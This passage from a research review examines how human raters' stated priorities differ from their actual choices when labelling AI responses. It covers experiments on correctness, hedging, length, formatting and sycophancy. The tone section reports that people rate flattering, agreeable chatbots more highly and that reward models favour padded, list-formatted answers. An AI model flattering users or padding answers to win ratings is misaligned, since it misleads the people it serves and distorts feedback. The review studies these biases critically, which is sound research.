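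The researchers added this analysis after writing their plan, and the rules for detecting requests missed about four fifths of those a human coder found. Requests also had no detectable link with the weight on length in the same conversation. One possible reason is that people ask for shorter answers when every response was too long, which doesn't show which one they preferred.

Participants' reasons for particular choices were much less useful for finding what they had rewarded. How strongly someone said "I chose this response because it was factual" depended mostly on how factual they thought it was. Across attributes, this association was 0.55 in standardized units, compared with 0.03 for the matching text feature and 0.05 for length. An auditor who read only the reasons would learn that participants wanted factual, helpful answers but could easily miss that they also rewarded length.

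### Predicting one person's choices

In PRISM, participants' stated priorities and comments barely helped predict which responses they would choose. A model with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. Adding a participant's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information did better. Letting the slider scores change the weights on text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 points. A more flexible model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

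Participants may still have wanted different things. The weight on length averaged 0.23 in units of each participant's own rating spread, with an estimated standard deviation across people of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. But the median participant had six conversations, and weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of 0.02. *PRISM-X* likewise found only a small gain from training on individual ratings.

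*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected more choices from each person. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose between 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used survey answers reached 62–63%, and the researchers conclude that stated preferences had limited use.

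The gap is probably much smaller than those figures suggest. Chung and colleagues tested the first model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. With ten test choices at a time, a model that guessed at random would average 74% on the best of ten independent tries. Successive rounds of training aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. A logistic regression on each reader's choices, without this selection, predicted about 62% correctly, no better than the best model with survey answers.

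The survey also matched the choices poorly, because it asked about favorite genres and broad qualities such as "thought provoking", while the passages differed in features such as dialogue and imagery. Chung and colleagues suggest that the questions may not have been comprehensive enough.

### Caregivers who put accuracy first

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang (2026) asked 191 US caregivers to rate the importance of eight qualities in a chatbot's answers about children's infections. Caregivers could give the same rating to at most three qualities, which prevented them from rating everything "very high". They then scored 1,146 GPT-4o responses on the same qualities and on overall satisfaction. A regression estimated how the odds of higher satisfaction changed with each one-point increase in a quality's five-point score, with the other seven scores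 held constant.

| Quality | Importance stated beforehand | Odds ratio per point (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) |
| Accuracy | High | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) |
| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) |
| Credibility | High | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Empathy and warmth | Low | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) |
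| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (0.82–1.33) |

Accuracy and credibility came first in the survey but third and fifth in the regression. Readability and warmth mattered more than caregivers had indicated, which would worry a developer. But the intervals for usefulness, thoroughness and accuracy overlap, so their order is uncertain.

More importantly, "accuracy" here means how accurate the caregiver thought the answer was. Huang didn't plant errors or compare the scores with a medical expert's. The scores were also mostly high, with a median of 4 out of 5 for every quality, and a quality whose scores hardly vary can't explain much of the difference in satisfaction. The regression also controls for usefulness, so if a caregiver finds an answer useless because it seems wrong, it attributes some of accuracy's effect to usefulness. The study therefore doesn't show that these caregivers were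 mistaken about their priorities.

Their comments included distinctions that a general question, such as a single slider for "detail" or "caution", would have hidden. Of 415 negative comments, 120 complained that a response was too long or indirect and 116 that it lacked detail. Those asking for detail often wanted something specific, such as when to see a doctor, rather than a longer answer. Caregivers welcomed disclaimers on treatment and dosage but found them patronizing on basic facts.

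### Which questions to ask and how to use the answers

Survey questions should ask raters about the same differences that the experiment varies. For example, "If two answers to this question made the same points, would you rather read 100 words or 400?" is a better question than "How important is conciseness?" Questions should also force a trade-off, such as whether the rater would accept one factual error in exchange for a fuller answer, because nearly everyone will say that accuracy is important, regardless of what they would give up for it.

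Questions that name the attributes should come after the last comparison, as should tasks that ask raters to find errors, so that they can't influence the choices. Chung and colleagues put their survey first because they feared that the passages would change how readers described their tastes. If resources allow, an auditor should ask the questions before the comparisons for a random half of the raters and after them for the other half, then compare both the answers and the choices across the two groups. An open question about what an ideal answer would look like should come before any question that names an attribute.

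The auditor can then compare what raters say they would choose with what they do choose, both normally and with a reliable fact-check of each response:

| Comparison (invented) | Say they would choose the first | Choose the first | Choose the first with a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer or long, bulleted wrong one | 90% | 44% | 80% |
| 100 words or 400 words, same claims | 70% | 31% | 35% |

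In the first row, most of the gap disappears when raters can see the error. They wanted correct answers but couldn't recognize them, so the developer should improve fact-checking before collecting more labels. In the second row, the fact-check makes little difference. Raters say they want short answers but keep choosing long ones, perhaps because they misjudge their own taste or think they ought to prefer brevity. Auditors can report this conflict, but the developer has to decide whether to follow what raters say or what they choose.

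Auditors shouldn't discard raters whose answers and choices conflict, because the reward model will still learn from their labels. They should also be cautious when they find no link between stated priorities and estimated weights, because the audit may have too few comparisons to detect one. In the invented audit, even the most efficient balanced design would need about 4,000 independent comparisons to detect a γ of 0.10 with 80% power, nearly eight times as many as it would need to estimate the average weights to a standard error of 0.1.

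## What controlled experiments have found about correctness, honesty, tone, length and formatting

In a controlled experiment, researchers change a property of an AI response and people judge the response. Few of these experiments measure attribute weights. Most collect ratings or record whether people accepted an answer, and only some ask people to choose between two responses, as raters do when they label a preference dataset. The most common flaw is aliasing, because many experiments change several things at once and so can't separate their effects.

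### Correctness

In *Style over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got higher ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This ranking depends on the size of each flaw, since a small error may bother people less than a drastic cut. Very short answers also tend to leave things out, so people may have been penalizing missing content.

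Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 and another group mark the errors in them. Refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. But the researchers relied on crowdworkers to find the errors rather than planting them, so any error the crowdworkers missed counted as correct text, which would shrink the estimated effect.

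In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) controlled correctness directly. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot, and varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Participants rated how well each answer was justified from 1 to 7. When answers had an explanation but no sources, correct ones averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51.

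Adding sources created a gap of 0.55 points between correct and wrong answers, although 189 of the participants never clicked on a link. This suggests that people value correctness when they have some way to recognize it. The main distortion is that Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. The result therefore applies to errors that people can't spot, and is weak evidence about obvious ones.

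People may also prefer a wrong answer because it matches what they are used to. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chats about a cold, a toddler's diarrhea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the same diagnosis, but one recommended treatment that followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended an antibiotic, an antidiarrheal drug or an injection, which Indian doctors often give in such cases despite the guidelines.

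Fifty-four participants chose the customary treatment in at least two of the three cases. The abstract describes this as a majority rejecting the guideline-based advice, but 54% isn't significantly different from half. Preferences also differed widely by education, with 72% of participants without a degree preferring the customary treatment, compared with 36% of those with one.

A second group of 100 saw the guideline-based advice with a short note on why the customary treatment was unnecessary or unsuitable. This time 85% preferred the guideline-based advice. The note works much like a fact-check, so the result supports the idea that many people choose wrong answers because they don't know the answers are wrong. The evidence is weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and because the guideline-based advice usually meant less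 treatment. One participant objected that "action is better than doing nothing", which is about inaction rather than accuracy.

### Honesty about uncertainty

Hosking and colleagues also tested the effect of confidence by giving language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers gave the cautious responses the lowest quality ratings and rated the assertive ones slightly higher than ordinary responses.

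The researchers then checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. Crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive text. They also reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. A confident tone can therefore raise a rater's opinion of a response partly by making its mistakes harder to notice, which would lower the weights on both correctness and admitting uncertainty.

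The low ratings for caution are harder to interpret. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from their main results, but the remaining cautious responses also tended to be shorter. The instruction also asked for doubt about everything, even when it was unreasonable. Raters who dislike a response that sounds unsure of basic facts may still welcome one that admits uncertainty about an open question, such as the purpose of Stonehenge.

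The value of a hedge seems to depend heavily on whether the doubt is warranted. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly those messages from an AI that were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 were added to correct messages, and acceptance of those messages fell from 87% to 49%.

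Both estimates come from small numbers of messages, and they measure acceptance, which isn't the same as preference, because someone can reject a hedged claim and still appreciate the hedge. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) didn't measure preference either. It attached uncertainty to single words, to steps in the reasoning or to the whole answer, and participants reported their confidence and trust rather than choosing between versions. Its materials would suit an audit, though, because the researchers fixed all eight answers in advance and made half of them wrong.

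Raters could easily confuse vagueness with honesty. A vague response makes many general claims without admitting any doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested vagueness with technical questions, and reward models disagreed with the human verdict on more than half of the pairs. The human verdicts are weak evidence of what ordinary raters prefer, because they came from three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

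None of these experiments had people choose between two answers that differed only in whether they admitted a justified doubt, so the weight on honesty is less certain than any other in this section.

### Tone

People tend to rate an AI more highly when it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality on average, both in a study with hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations. In a study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say it understood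 them or was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

These comparisons don't show whether sycophancy attracts people or its absence puts them off. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, addressed this by including a chatbot with no special instructions. They assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with either this chatbot or one of three other versions of the same language model. One of the three put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two were sycophantic to different degrees.

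On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one on respect and 0.64 points lower on satisfaction. But they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. On one test, the ordinary version's answers matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, whereas a neutral model's would match about half the time. Making a chatbot less agreeable therefore seems to lower its ratings, while making it more agreeable does little to raise them.

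Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment discussed matters of opinion, and the researchers measured accuracy on separate test questions. Participants therefore never had to choose between accuracy and approval, although the paper's title suggests that they gave up accuracy for approval. The instructions also changed warmth along with agreement, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

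*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or mildly affirming responses than for critical ones, but fell once the responses became sycophantic. An audit that tests only two levels of tone can't detect this rise and fall.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the only experiment that used paired choices, found no preference for agreeable answers. People picked a more agreeable rewrite over the original answer about half the time. This is probably because the questions expressed opinions that the researchers had generated, such as that modern art is lazy, so the raters were judging flattery aimed at someone else. In the other studies, people were usually judging how an AI had treated them. An auditor should therefore check whether the original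 raters wrote their own prompts, and set up the audit the same way.

An experiment can also vary friendliness without varying agreement. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people try to find an embassy on a map with help from either a friendly or a direct chatbot. On a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, the friendly chatbot scored 101.9 and the direct one 95.9, a small to moderate effect (0.36 standard deviations). People who used the friendly chatbot also found the embassy more often (76% against 62%).

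The study reports no significant difference in preference, but the item asked whether participants would rather have asked a human, not which tone they preferred. Participants also couldn't compare the two tones, because each used only one of the chatbots. The larger problem is that the friendly chatbot also repeated its directions when people seemed confused and commented on nearby landmarks, so some of the satisfaction may have come from this extra help.

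Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people tell a chatbot about a plan such as eating a large pizza, and the chatbot advised against it. Polite advice provoked less anger than direct advice and was more persuasive, but participants found it dull. The direct version gave orders ("You should not..."), so participants may have been reacting to the commands more than to the lack of warmth.

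### Length

Regressions on existing labels usually find that longer responses win more often. The closest experimental test found the opposite for human judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used the double rewrite to have GPT-4o lengthen answers and change nothing else. Three people judged each pair. Where a majority had a preference, they chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, while reward models scored it higher in 60.1%.

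This effect has the opposite sign from the length weight in the invented audit, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for long answers in real datasets is a preference for what they contain. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their answers were a single sentence unless they included an explanation, and adding one (up to 180 words in all) raised the rating of a correct answer's justification from 2.58 to 5.52. A question about justification naturally favors explanations, but the rating of the answer's usefulness as a basis for action rose almost as much, from 2.56 to 5.14.

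The evidence against padding is still weak. With 89 usable pairs, the 95% interval for the 33.7% figure runs from about 25% to 44%. Raters also agreed poorly, scoring 71.9% on a measure where three people choosing at random between two options would average 75%. Tie votes can pull the score below 75%, however.

The longer versions may have been worse in other ways too. In the paper's example, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training". In a separate set of pairs, people chose the jargon-heavy version only 20.9% of the time, so pompous wording could explain part of their dislike of the long answers. Existing labels did not show this dislike of jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

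Length may also affect whether people notice errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to 15 reasoning problems, seven of which had a planted error in the conclusion. Participants recognized an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when they were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long.

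However, each problem came with only one answer, so the short, medium and long answers were to different problems. With only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, one unusually easy problem could produce the whole pattern. The longest answer had 150 words, which would count as short to medium in the invented audit. The study is a good reason to test whether the correctness weight changes with length, but it isn't enough to establish how the weight changes.

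### Formatting

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is again the most direct test, this time of structure. GPT-4o rewrote answers to be more structured, typically by turning prose into a list. Reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in about 15%, so the human majority must have preferred it in at least roughly three quarters of pairs.

That effect is much larger than the one in existing labels. In the sample of training data, structured responses beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time. Even that figure may partly reflect length, since Zilinskas and colleagues found that controlling for length and language nearly halved the association between bold text and winning. The experimental effect may be larger because structure stands out more when the content is otherwise the same. The sample of prompts may also matter, because short, factual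 questions often suit a list.

GPT-4o was supposed to remove the structure in the second rewrite, but the instruction printed in the appendix is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, but it makes the experiment hard to check. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the pairs didn't isolate structure. The study also treats structure as a single property, so it can't show whether people like bullets, headings or a clearer order.

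### The effects side by side

The table reports each result in the study's own measure, because a point on a satisfaction scale can't be converted into a win rate. "Confidence" means confidence that the named attribute caused the result.

| Attribute | What the researchers changed | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct or wrong answer, with an explanation and no sources (Kim and colleagues) | Justification rated 5.52 or 5.51 out of 7 | Moderate, for errors that are hard to spot |
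| Correctness | Guideline-based or customary treatment (Raghunath and colleagues) | 46% mostly chose the guideline-based advice, and 85% in a group that saw a reason | Low, because the treatments differed in more than accuracy |
| Honesty | Cautious or assertive style (Hosking and colleagues) | Cautious responses got the lowest quality ratings | Low, because caution also changed length and refusals |
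| Honesty | Hedges on wrong messages (*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*) | Acceptance fell from 59% to 34% | Moderate for acceptance, none for preference |
| Tone | Sycophantic or not (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*) | Quality rated 9% higher | Moderate, since two studies agree |
| Tone | Accuracy-first or ordinary chatbot (Naveed and Fain) | Satisfaction 0.64 points lower out of 5 | Moderate for the whole style, low for agreement alone |
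| Tone | Friendly or direct chatbot (Derner and colleagues) | Satisfaction 6.0 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133 | Low to moderate, because the friendly one gave extra help |
| Tone | Agreeable rewrite, judged by third parties (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*) | Chosen about 50% of the time | Moderate, but only for flattery of someone else |
| Length | Longer rewrite meant to add nothing (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*) | Chosen in 33.7% of pairs | Low to moderate, because the wording may have changed |
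| Formatting | More structured rewrite (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*) | Chosen in about three quarters of pairs or more | Moderate, if the printed instruction is a mistake |

### Exchange rates that nobody has measured

No experiment with human judges appears to have varied all five attributes at once. A preliminary study by Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, varied style most broadly. Ten people in the UK used sliders to adjust nine features of a response, such as friendliness, richness and authoritativeness, until they liked the result. The study had no slider for correctness and produced only 162 usable choices, far fewer than the invented audit would need.

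Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring a trade-off that involves correctness. When their answers included sources, being correct raised the justification rating by 0.55 points, while having an explanation raised it by 1.54, or 2.8 times as much. A wrong answer with an explanation was rated higher (5.44) than a correct one without (4.45). The ratio surely exaggerates the importance of explanations relative to correctness, since the question was about justification. It also doesn't measure a trade-off between correctness and length, because the explanations added information as well as words.

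The five attributes form ten pairs, each with its own trade-off. For an audit, the most important trade-off is how much extra length makes up for an error when the claims are otherwise the same. Wu and Aji compare errors with brevity, but they rank flaws and don't estimate this amount. It is also unknown how much warmth or structure makes up for an error, or how much more correct a response must be to offset an admission of doubt. There is therefore no measurement of the comparison at the center of the invented audit, between a short correct answer and a long, bulleted wrong one.

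Combining the rows of the table can't fill these gaps, because even the studies that report choices differ in raters, prompts and noise levels. Separate experiments also can't reveal interactions, such as whether people forgive an error more easily in a friendly response.

An experiment smaller than the full audit could measure the most important rate. It would cross one checkable error with two or three lengths, keep the other claims fixed, and give a random half of the raters a fact-check.
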